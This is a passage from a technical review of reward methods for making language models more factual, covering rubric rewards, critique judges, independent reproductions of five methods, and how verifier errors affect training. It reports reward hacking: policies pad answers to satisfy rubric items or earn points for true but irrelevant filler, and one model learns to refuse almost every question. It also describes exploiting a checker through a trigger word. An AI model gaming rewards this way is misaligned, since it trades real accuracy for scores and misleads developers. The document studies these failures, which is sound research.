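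### Several objectives in DPO

Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model to which a developer could add scores. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, put the other objectives into the loss instead. With two objectives, overall preference and factuality, their loss is:

loss = −log sigmoid((βm − (1 − w)Δf) / w)

Here, m measures how far training has shifted the policy toward the chosen answer, Δf is the chosen answer's lead on a factuality score, and w is the weight on the annotators' preference. F-DPO has a similar structure and defines m the same way, but its margin depends only on whether each answer counts as hallucinated.

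In the earlier example, the polished but false answer won 80% of its comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of 1.39 points. Suppose a factuality model scores it two points below the correct answer. With equal weights, the best value of βm is 0.5 × 1.39 − 0.5 × 2, or −0.31, so training moves the policy toward the correct answer even though most annotators chose the false one.

Zhou and colleagues prove that their method has the same ideal policy as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of rewards. They tested it on safety and, using data from Fine-Grained RLHF, on long answers. It matched or outperformed reinforcement learning with about a third of the computation. Each value of w requires its own training run and produces a policy with a different balance between the objectives, so the developer can compare finished policies before choosing one. But factuality affects the update only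 through Δf, so if the factuality model misses an error, it will not correct the annotators' choice.

### Probabilities for each grade

An ordinary reward model might give 6 points both to an answer that everyone finds decent and to one that most people love and a few find badly wrong. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that returns a probability for each grade from 1 to 9. It needs no extra head because it uses the language model's next-token probabilities for the digits "1" to "9". Training raises the probability that a grade drawn for the chosen answer is higher than one drawn for the rejected answer. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case in which every answer's distribution has the same shape and only its position varies.

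Suppose a plain, correct answer is certain to get a 6, while a polished, false one has an 80% chance of an 8 and a 20% chance of a 1. The false answer ranks higher by average grade, 6.6 to 6. Ranking by the lowest plausible grade would put the correct answer first, and Siththaranjan and colleagues reduced the number of wins for harmful answers by ranking this way. The 2026 method's final score is the average, so it omits the spread. Its training loss still improved accuracy by 1.1–2.1% over a Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model.

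Grades on a fixed scale can also give a score an absolute meaning, which comparisons cannot. The researchers labeled some answers "bad", "normal" or "good" and trained the model to keep their grades within 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. This cut the calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, from 10.6% to 5.2%. A developer could block poor answers by setting a threshold on this scale. However, the grades measure overall quality, so a wide spread of grades might reflect disagreement about tone as easily as doubt about a fact.

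### A checklist for each prompt

A rubric divides the judgment in a different way. It is a checklist of things that a good answer to one particular prompt should contain or avoid. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model reads the prompt and a reference answer, writes 7 to 20 items and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A judge, GPT-4o mini, then marks whether an answer meets each item, and the reward is:

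reward = total weight of the items met / total weight of all items

One prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose), but the reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq to avoid overcorrection. The table shows how two invented answers would score under the experiment's weights.

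| Item | Weight | Wrong dose, full explanation | Right dose, less detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| applies the formula | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | no | yes |
| explains why the correction is partial | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | yes | no |
| uses the patient's data | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | yes | no |
| covers the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | yes | yes |
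| **Reward** | 5.3 in total | **0.81** | **0.81** |

The individual verdicts show that one answer has a dangerous error and the other is merely brief. The sum hides this completely.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than the weighted sum. The next table compares rewards of this kind on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with checklists written by physicians. The policies started from Qwen2.5-7B.

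| Basis for the judge's rating | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The judge's own opinion | 23.9% |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points compared with having it score without one, and turning the same kind of reference answer into a rubric added 4.2 points. Much of the gain therefore came from telling the judge what a correct answer looks like. In a separate comparison, rubric items about pitfalls made no difference, as policies trained with and without them both scored 37.2%. This is perhaps because a model writing a rubric in advance can't easily predict which mistakes a policy will make.

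Newer methods try to make the lists more reliable. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several models write a checklist for the same question, keeps the items that most of them include, and checks that the reference answer meets every essential item. If the reference fails one, the item is probably wrong or unnecessary. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) concludes that rubrics complement rewards based on verifiable answers. In one study it covers, combining the two worked better than using either alone.

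### What a checklist leaves out

A policy can satisfy a rubric and still become less accurate, as Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with rubric rewards on medical and scientific questions, then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 assess the results.

The verifier that marked the items during training was part of the problem. When GPT-4o mini was the verifier, the three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited medical items early in training and 65% by the end. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both verifiers made much the same mistakes. They credited an item after finding only some of its required parts, inferred a statement that the answer never made, or accepted something that was only on the same general topic.

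A better verifier did not solve the other part of the problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three judges preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

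The likely reason is how the rubrics were weighted. Items that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and items that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. A policy that writes more can meet more of the "contains" items, and it loses no points for a false statement that no item mentions. Training raised the share of "contains" items that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of penalty items met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also became longer and included more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that these are correlations. They did not rebalance the weights to see whether accuracy recovered, and they ran each setup only once.

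HealthBench has a similar imbalance, with 76.1% of its weight on content that should be present. Some of the gain that Gunjal and colleagues measured on HealthBench could therefore come from longer answers that cover more items rather than from fewer errors.

### Veto or weighted sum

In the bicarbonate example, a veto would set the reward to zero for any answer that fails an essential item, so the answer with the wrong dose would score 0 and the brief one would keep its 0.81. With a fixed checklist, a large weight can have nearly the same effect. If the dose item weighed more than the other six together, every answer with the right dose would outrank every answer with the wrong one. But an answer can contain any number of true claims, so no fixed penalty per false claim ensures that an error-free answer always outranks one with errors.

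Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, build a veto into a judge's instructions. These instructions, which they call an evaluation skill, are about a page of text with a procedure and some principles that the judge uses for every prompt in a domain. To create a skill, DeepSeek-V4-Flash analyzes judgments on 100 cases with known answers, proposes several procedures and keeps the version that does best on those cases. Under the factuality skill, an answer with any hallucinated detail is "automatically inferior to one without such flaws", regardless of style or length. The judge uses relevance, clarity and how well an answer follows instructions only to compare the remaining answers.

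The table shows results on the factuality part of RewardBench 2.

| Judge | No guidance | Rubric written by the judge | Evaluation skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.2% | 45.3% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.1% | 65.0% | 84.4% |

The rubrics made both judges worse. Yue and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash classify 200 of Qwen3-8B's failures from each part of the benchmark. It attributed 34.2% of them to missing criteria and another 24.1% to criteria that were rigid or did not fit the answers. Here the judge wrote the rubric from the prompt alone, without seeing a reference answer or the four candidates, so it could not tailor the rubric to the decisive difference between them, such as a wrong release year in the third answer.

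The skill's advantage may be partly specific to this test, because each item has exactly one accurate answer, which suits a veto best, and the 100 practice cases came from the same benchmark. A skill's priorities also have to match the task. When Qwen3-8B used a skill developed for staying on topic, its accuracy on factuality fell by about a fifth.

Yue and colleagues did not use these skills in reinforcement learning, where a veto has two further drawbacks. If every sampled answer contains an error, they all get the same reward, as with other yes-or-no rewards. A veto also magnifies the verifier's mistakes. If a verifier wrongly rejects 3% of true claims, a perfect answer with 30 claims would lose about 3% of its reward on average under a sum, but a veto would give it zero about 60% of the time.

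### Judges that write before they score

Some reward models write a critique before reaching a verdict. CLoud critiques one answer and then gives it a numerical score, while others compare two answers in writing and pick one. Unlike a score, a written critique can include a particular date or name, but writing one does not necessarily make the verdict more accurate. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* cites results for models with 27 billion parameters, in which a Bradley-Terry model averaged 68.6% on four benchmarks, CLoud 68.7% and DeepSeek-GRM, which also writes critiques, 69.9%. On the benchmark that tests for verifiably correct answers, in areas such as mathematics, science and code, the Bradley-Terry model scored highest of the three with 66.7%, compared with 62.4% for CLoud and 59.8% for DeepSeek-GRM.

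One weakness is the usual training signal, which rewards the correct pick whatever the critique says. The critique-writing models that Wang and colleagues studied often picked the right answer for a wrong reason. The researchers therefore added a reward for resembling human critiques:

1. The reward model writes a critique of two answers and picks one.
2. GPT-5 mini extracts the main points from this critique and from a human critique of the same pair.
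3. If the pick is wrong, the reward is zero.
4. If the pick is right, the reward is 1, plus a bonus if the two sets of points overlap enough.

The human critiques come from HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer2. Most preference datasets have no human critiques, so a second reward model learns to predict the bonus and supplies it for pairs that lack them. This second model keeps learning during training because the critiques change as the first model improves.

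For a model with 7 billion parameters, the bonus raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, but that is not the average of the scores it lists.) Single-score models of about the same size did better. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, for example, averaged 68.7%, although its base model and training data were different. The critique-writing model with 32 billion parameters reached 73.0%, slightly above the 71.8% of a single-score model with 70 billion.

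The bonus had a clearer effect on the policies. Wang and colleagues trained one policy with the improved reward model and another with a version that had learned only from correct picks. Four language models compared the policies' answers and preferred the first policy's in 52.3% of cases and the second's in 39.4%. The first policy's answers were also shorter. The models judged overall quality, and nobody checked the claims in the answers.

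#### When is a critique a check?

A critique checks a claim if the judge has relevant evidence and its verdict depends on that evidence. FARCA tests whether the verdict depends on the evidence. A judge that sees only the prompt and the answer has to rely on memory, even if it writes that it has verified every date. The factuality skill of Yue and colleagues is an instruction to verify each claim, but it supplies no evidence. The judge can still apply its existing knowledge more strictly, which probably explains much of the improvement on RewardBench 2. Skills raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy only from 53.5% to 54.3% on pairs of medical answers adapted from HealthBench, which require more specialized knowledge. Guessing would score 50%.

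Training on human critiques has a similar limit. It led Wang and colleagues' reward model to use "incorrect" and "unusable" more often and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. But the bonus measures agreement with a person, so it does not reward the model for finding an error that the person missed, and the model can learn to use the language of fact-checking without consulting a source.

Two language models tested as graders of the critiques were much less accurate without a human critique to compare against. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labeled by hand, GPT-5 mini correctly judged whether a critique was sound only 49.0% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 85.7% when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique. With the same comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 73.5% to 91.8%.

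### What survives the return to one number?

The same objection applies to all these methods, because a formula combines the attribute scores, grades or checklist results into one number before the policy learns from them. A critique affects training only through the verdict that follows it. Under GRPO, the two bicarbonate answers would have the same advantage, so training would reinforce the wrong dose if the rest of the group scored lower.

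Over many samples, the reward can still favor the right dose, but the other items add noise, as other claims do when one score covers them all. Adding dimensions removes this noise only if some of the scores apply to parts of an answer, as in Fine-Grained RLHF.

Attribute ratings can improve a reward model during its training, even if the policy is later trained on a single score. Zhang and colleagues trained policies with their joint reward model, using either its single-score head alone or the average of both heads. A larger preference model rated the policies about equally. The attribute ratings had already improved the body that both heads share, so the separate scores were no longer needed. This suggests that the main benefit came from richer labels rather than richer output, although the larger model did not check facts either.

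Separate verdicts also help developers find out what went wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues could trace the drop in accuracy to a likely cause because they saw which items the policy had learned to satisfy. A developer can then add items about errors, raise their weight or make one a veto. With a single learned score, the balance between accuracy and completeness is spread across thousands of model parameters, where it is hard to see.

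A critique can also be used to rewrite an answer. Wang and colleagues had their reward model choose the two best answers from a 7-billion-parameter model and critique them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote a new answer using the critiques. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the score rose from 3.4% for the original answers to 7.0%, compared with 4.6% for choosing the best of eight. Critiques from the reward model without human feedback produced 6.6%, so much of the improvement may come from Gemini, which is far stronger than the model whose answers it rewrote. A developer could train the policy on these corrected answers, which would show it the right date instead of only lowering the score for the wrong one, but the experiment did not include this training.

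## Do the reported gains hold up under independent testing?

Most of the results so far come from the researchers who developed the methods. Each group chose its own base model, training data, judge and metric, so the gains are hard to compare and it is unclear whether other researchers would get them. In October 2026, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reported the first independent attempt to reproduce five of these methods: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and the Meta researchers' reward for precision, detail and relevance, called FactGRPO in the study. The team first rebuilt each method in its original setup, then trained the same model with each method and ran the same tests on the results. The team did not fully reproduce any method's results, and no method substantially improved on the model before training.

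### Each method in its original setup

FAITH is for models that know an answer but fail to give it. As Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *FAITH*, the model answers each training question six times. The share of correct answers indicates whether it knows the fact, and the spread of meanings among the answers indicates how consistently it expresses it. Together they place the question in one of four "knowledge states", which the method describes in words in the prompt. PPO then trains the model on this reward:

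reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + (2, 1, −1 or −2, depending on the knowledge state)

Finally, a separate model corrects the answer using Wikipedia passages. The state in this formula depends only on the question, so the bonus or penalty is the same for every answer to a question and cannot favor one over another. The formula also gives no point for a refusal.

The table compares published results with those of the reproduction team.

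| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | lead in biography precision over standard training | 5.6 points | 2.6 points |
| FLAME | win rate against standard training on general prompts | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, retrained | change in F1@100 | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, released model | SimpleQA accuracy, refusals excluded | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO | biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
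| FAITH, without the final correction | average gain in precision from PPO | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |

In an independent replication, FLAME made biographies more accurate than standard training did, but it also reduced helpfulness, which the original paper did not find. The replication team had to replace FLAME's unreleased reward models and use a newer judge, so it could not determine why the results differed.

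FactAlign's retrained version lacked the general preference data included in the original training. The original paper's test without those data also showed a small loss (0.4 points), so most of the published gain seems to depend on the data and not on sentence-level feedback alone. FactAlign's released model did beat its base model by 2.7 points on 190 prompts. For comparison, scoring one unchanged model twice on 64 prompts gave results 1.5 points apart.

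KnowRL's figures reproduced almost exactly, but they are misleading. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the released model declined to answer 93.0%, up from 10.2% before training, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Accuracy rose only because the measure leaves out refusals, so two correct answers out of 35 attempts scored higher than nine out of 449. The results of the team's own training runs also depended heavily on the settings. With the learning rate in the released code, or without the initial round of supervised examples, the model ended up refusing 97–100% of the time, which is the behavior KnowRL's reward encourages on hard questions.

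### Five methods on one model

For the common test, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each method, using low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights that are trained while the original model stays frozen. The prompts asked for biographies or came from Alpaca-Fact, the fact-seeking instructions in AlpacaEval. VeriScore checked each claim in the long answers against ten web search results, and a language model labeled each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the prompt. The table gives the biography results.

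| Model | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only | F1@20, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

Only two improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant. FAITH had higher precision on relevant claims, but only because its answers contained almost nothing. Its biographies averaged three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. FactGRPO raised F1 on relevant claims by 0.017, but this small gain was no longer significant when the team raised the target number of claims from 20 to 23. The gain also may not come from the reward. Without the relevance filter, supervised training raised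 F1 from 0.370 to 0.394, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 0.383.

On Alpaca-Fact, no method improved significantly on any measure. On short questions, FLAME, FactAlign and KnowRL stayed within two points of the untrained model. FactGRPO's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 41.6% to 23.1%, and FAITH's fell to 17.0%. Both drops occurred during supervised training, before either method applied its reward. Across the methods, the alignment step changed short-answer accuracy by at most 0.7 points and long-answer precision and F1 by less than three. On-policy and offline training gave similar results.

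The test could detect a difference as small as 0.017, so it would have revealed a gain of 20 points. But it does not show that the original methods would fail at full scale:

- FactGRPO trained for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, and its reward barely rose.
- FLAME normally trains a model on its own factual answers, but here the 8B model learned from answers by Llama 2 70B.
- FAITH lacked its final correction, which accounts for most of its published gain of about ten points.
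- The team trained each method only once, on a single base model and with small adapters.

The FactGRPO result is therefore weak evidence against Meta's gain of 23 points, but stronger evidence that the method does not produce large gains with limited resources. The long-answer test is also harsh on FAITH. The reproduction team argues that FAITH's developers present it as a general method for factuality, but Dong and colleagues define the task as giving short answers and test FAITH only on short questions.

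### What the rewards favored

The main term in FactGRPO's reward rises with the number of supported claims, whether or not they answer the question. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one trained model wrote that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 for factuality, about the same as an answer with 13 claims, all supported. An answer about Suarez with 12 of its 20 claims supported would score only 0.57, and the relevance term could add at most 0.1, too little to close the gap.

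This example came from a first run that left out the relevance term by mistake, but restoring the term, which contributed 0.03 on average, barely changed the results. The reward still rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, which the team calls filler.

The team describes this as reward hacking, but the evidence that training caused the filler is weak. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained filler, at the low end of the 36–46% range for methods that wrote long answers. Filtering out irrelevant claims also lowered FactGRPO's biography precision less than the untrained model's. The formula rewards filler, but the reward barely rose during the run, so the model could not have exploited it much.

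KnowRL and FAITH had a more basic problem, since both were designed for short questions with a reference answer. On long prompts, KnowRL's model did not write the tags that the format term of its reward requires. The factuality term looked up Wikipedia articles by title, which open-ended questions do not supply, so the only remaining signal was the verdict on the answer. FAITH's model learned from short reference answers, and its biographies were already down to three words each before PPO began.

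The team also scored every method's answers with every other method's reward. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers higher than FLAME's own. FactGRPO's reward scored FactGRPO's answers highest, but only because the other models did not use the required format. A high reward score was therefore a poor indicator of accuracy, even when the reward was designed to measure it.

### Other groups' results

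Two other groups retrained a reward like Meta's as a baseline for their own methods. Chen and colleagues found that it worked well on Qwen3-8B but lowered general quality. Their results for the smaller Qwen3-4B are similar. The VeriScore reward cut unsupported claims from 66.2% to 46.9%, and their own Binary RAR cut them to 37.7%.

*Only Say What You Know* gives a less favorable picture of both rewards. The table shows average F1 scores on five sets of prompts.

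| Model | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Both rewards improved Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the five-method comparison, by more than six points. The researchers had also first used examples to teach Llama to reason, which may account for part of the gain. Neither reward made much difference on the two smaller Qwen models.

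The groups' different metrics don't explain their conflicting results. Chen and colleagues measured only the share of false claims, but Binary RAR removed mostly false claims from the biographies in their tests, so F1 with K at 20 would have risen from about 0.35 to 0.51. In the other group's tests of the same model and reward, the biography score went from 39.9 to 40.1. Differences in training prompts, training length or the evidence used in scoring could account for the gap. Each group also had more reason to tune its own method than a competitor's.

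*Only Say What You Know* uses claim checks without reinforcement learning. VeriScore rates each step of the model's reasoning, and the model learns to label its steps as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 rewrites the training answers to leave out or tone down whatever came from unreliable steps. This raised the average score by 2.6 to 10.3 points on the four models. VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so this result needs an independent test, as the others do.

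### Can claim checkers be trusted as judges?

All these comparisons rely on automatic scores, and the reproduction team found that changes in scoring often mattered more than the choice of method:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Count only relevant claims | precision falls by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on Alpaca-Fact for methods that answer at length |
| Check biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web | precision falls by about 20 points |
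| Raise K from 5 to 29 | the untrained model's biography F1 falls from 0.442 to 0.331 |
| Ignore answers with no claims | FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact rises from 10.1% to 78.1% |
| Replace GPT-4o with GPT-OSS-120B on short answers | up to a third of the TruthfulQA verdicts change |

Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search supported. Checking against Wikipedia instead of web search also moved FLAME and FactGRPO from below the untrained model to above it, and FactGRPO's lead was significant. A developer who had checked only Wikipedia would therefore have judged FactGRPO more favorably.

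Splitting an answer into claims also adds noise. When the team ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced the same list of claims less than half the time. It also counted song titles as claims and gave one biography separate credit for calling its subject "a community leader" and "an community leader".

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) used two checkers to decide whether cited sources supported 9,226 claims. One accepted 51% and the other 52%, but they disagreed on a quarter of the claims. Although such disagreements have little effect when comparing averages, they matter much more if each verdict becomes the reward for its own claim.

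Some of the disagreement comes from missing evidence. Search results often include only a short snippet of a page, and *ElementCheck* describes a newer checker, FaStFact, that reads larger parts of documents for this reason. Better evidence helps only if the verifier uses it, and *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) cites studies in which supplied evidence did not always override models' prior beliefs.

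#### The human audit

Two members of the reproduction team checked a sample of 300 claims by hand. They worked independently, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts, and judged whether up to ten search results supported each claim. They agreed on 78% of the claims. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

VeriScore's precision scores are therefore probably too low. In the untrained model's biographies, it accepted an average of 12.0 of 27.6 claims, or about 43 in every 100. (The 35.1% precision given earlier is the average of each biography's score.) If the audit's rates apply there, 42 of those 43 claims had support, as did about 20 of the 57 it rejected. About 62% of the claims would then have support, and VeriScore would have missed 32% of those. This is a rough estimate, because the audit mixed claims from six models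 and two sets of prompts, and its rates exclude claims on which annotators disagreed. The share of true claims could be higher, since some claims without support may be true.

The relevance labels had a similar weakness. They were correct for 99% of the claims kept but only 55% of those removed, so the drop of 4 to 15 points overstates how much irrelevant material the answers contained.

### How a mistaken verifier affects training

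A metric that is too low for every model can still rank them correctly. A reward has to do more, because training acts on each verdict. For a verifier that makes random mistakes, the average verdict on a claim is:

average verdict = a + (1 − a − b) × (1 if the claim has support, otherwise 0)

Here a is the chance of accepting an unsupported claim and b is the chance of rejecting a supported one. The first term is the same for all claims, so subtracting the average reward removes it. These errors multiply the expected difference in reward between a supported claim and an unsupported one by 1 − a − b, which is called Youden's index, or J. In the biography example, a is about 0.03 and b about 0.32, so J is about 0.65.

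*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simplified model of GRPO, training improves the policy if J is positive, changes nothing on average if J is zero, and makes the policy worse if J is negative. Experiments on Python problems showed the same pattern. By this theory, VeriScore's mistakes would slow learning without reversing it, though the slowdown could be large. With 30 claims sharing one score, it took about 80 answers to move a claim in the right direction 95% of the time. At a J of 0.65, it would take about 190.

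More computation may not make up for this. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests the prediction that noise only slows learning, using two small Qwen models on grade-school mathematics. Noise still reduced accuracy when the researchers sampled many more answers per problem.

The distribution of errors matters as well as their number. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write programs and deliberately reversed some of the test results. Reversing every result for a random 20% of the groups of answers lowered the score by less than one point on average. Reversing the results of individual answers 10% of the time lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. When a 4-billion-parameter language model replaced the real tests, the score reached only 0.704, though this figure comes from a single run.

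#### When a verifier rejects true claims

VeriScore's false rejections are unlikely to be random, because a search is more likely to fail on an obscure person than on a famous one. If every sampled answer contains the same true claim and the verifier always rejects it, all their scores fall together and the error mostly cancels. The error matters more when some answers omit the claim. Under FactGRPO's main term, an answer with 12 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.571. Adding a true claim that the search can't confirm lowers the score to 0.545, so training favors the answer that omits it.

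A policy trained this way may learn to state what is easy to confirm instead of what is true and useful. This would fit the safe generalities that Chen and colleagues saw after training with VeriScore, although they did not test whether false rejections were the cause.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the worst errors are false acceptances that a policy can learn to trigger. In one arithmetic experiment, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. False rejections are usually less harmful. Policies trained to write programs scored 20.8 without verifier errors. At the same J of 0.3, they scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. Nearly all the training studies in the review used Qwen models, and most concerned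 mathematics, so the figures may not carry over to long factual answers.

Even a perfect verifier would accept filler such as a claim about what garden designers do, because the claim is true. Gupta and Joshi separate errors in the verdict from errors in the choice of what to reward. Filler is an error of the second kind, and a better verifier fixes only the first.

#### Correcting for known errors

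If developers know a verifier's error rates, they can adjust the reward to correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections. The "backward" correction uses both error rates to make the reward correct on average. For a single verdict, it subtracts a and divides by J. With the rates from the biography example, an accepted claim would count as 1.49 and a rejected one as −0.05. A supported claim would then earn 1 on average and an unsupported one 0.

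The "forward" correction needs only the rate of false rejections. Cai, Wang and colleagues estimate this rate during training by having a small language model recheck answers that the main verifier rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking about 10% of rejections was enough. When the verifier's errors depended on an answer's format, the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With a real verifier, it added only 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* similarly estimates how often rewards are wrong, then adjusts the training signal.

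These corrections assume that every true claim is equally likely to be rejected. If a search misses 10% of true claims about famous people and 60% of those about obscure people, correcting with a single average rate would leave the policy biased toward famous people. A developer could run a second, more thorough search on a sample of rejected claims to measure how much the rate varies by subject, then correct each group separately.

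Another option is to rely mainly on the verdicts that are usually right. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does this by training only on rejections. It is meant for verifiers whose rejections are more reliable than their acceptances, the opposite of VeriScore. When a language model checked its own mathematics, its rejections were nearly always correct, but it caught only 9–13% of the wrong answers on one benchmark, so many of the answers it accepted were wrong. For VeriScore, the equivalent would be to reinforce accepted claims and give rejections little weight. That would reduce the penalty for true claims that the search missed, but also for invented ones, and the policy could still earn rewards for filler.
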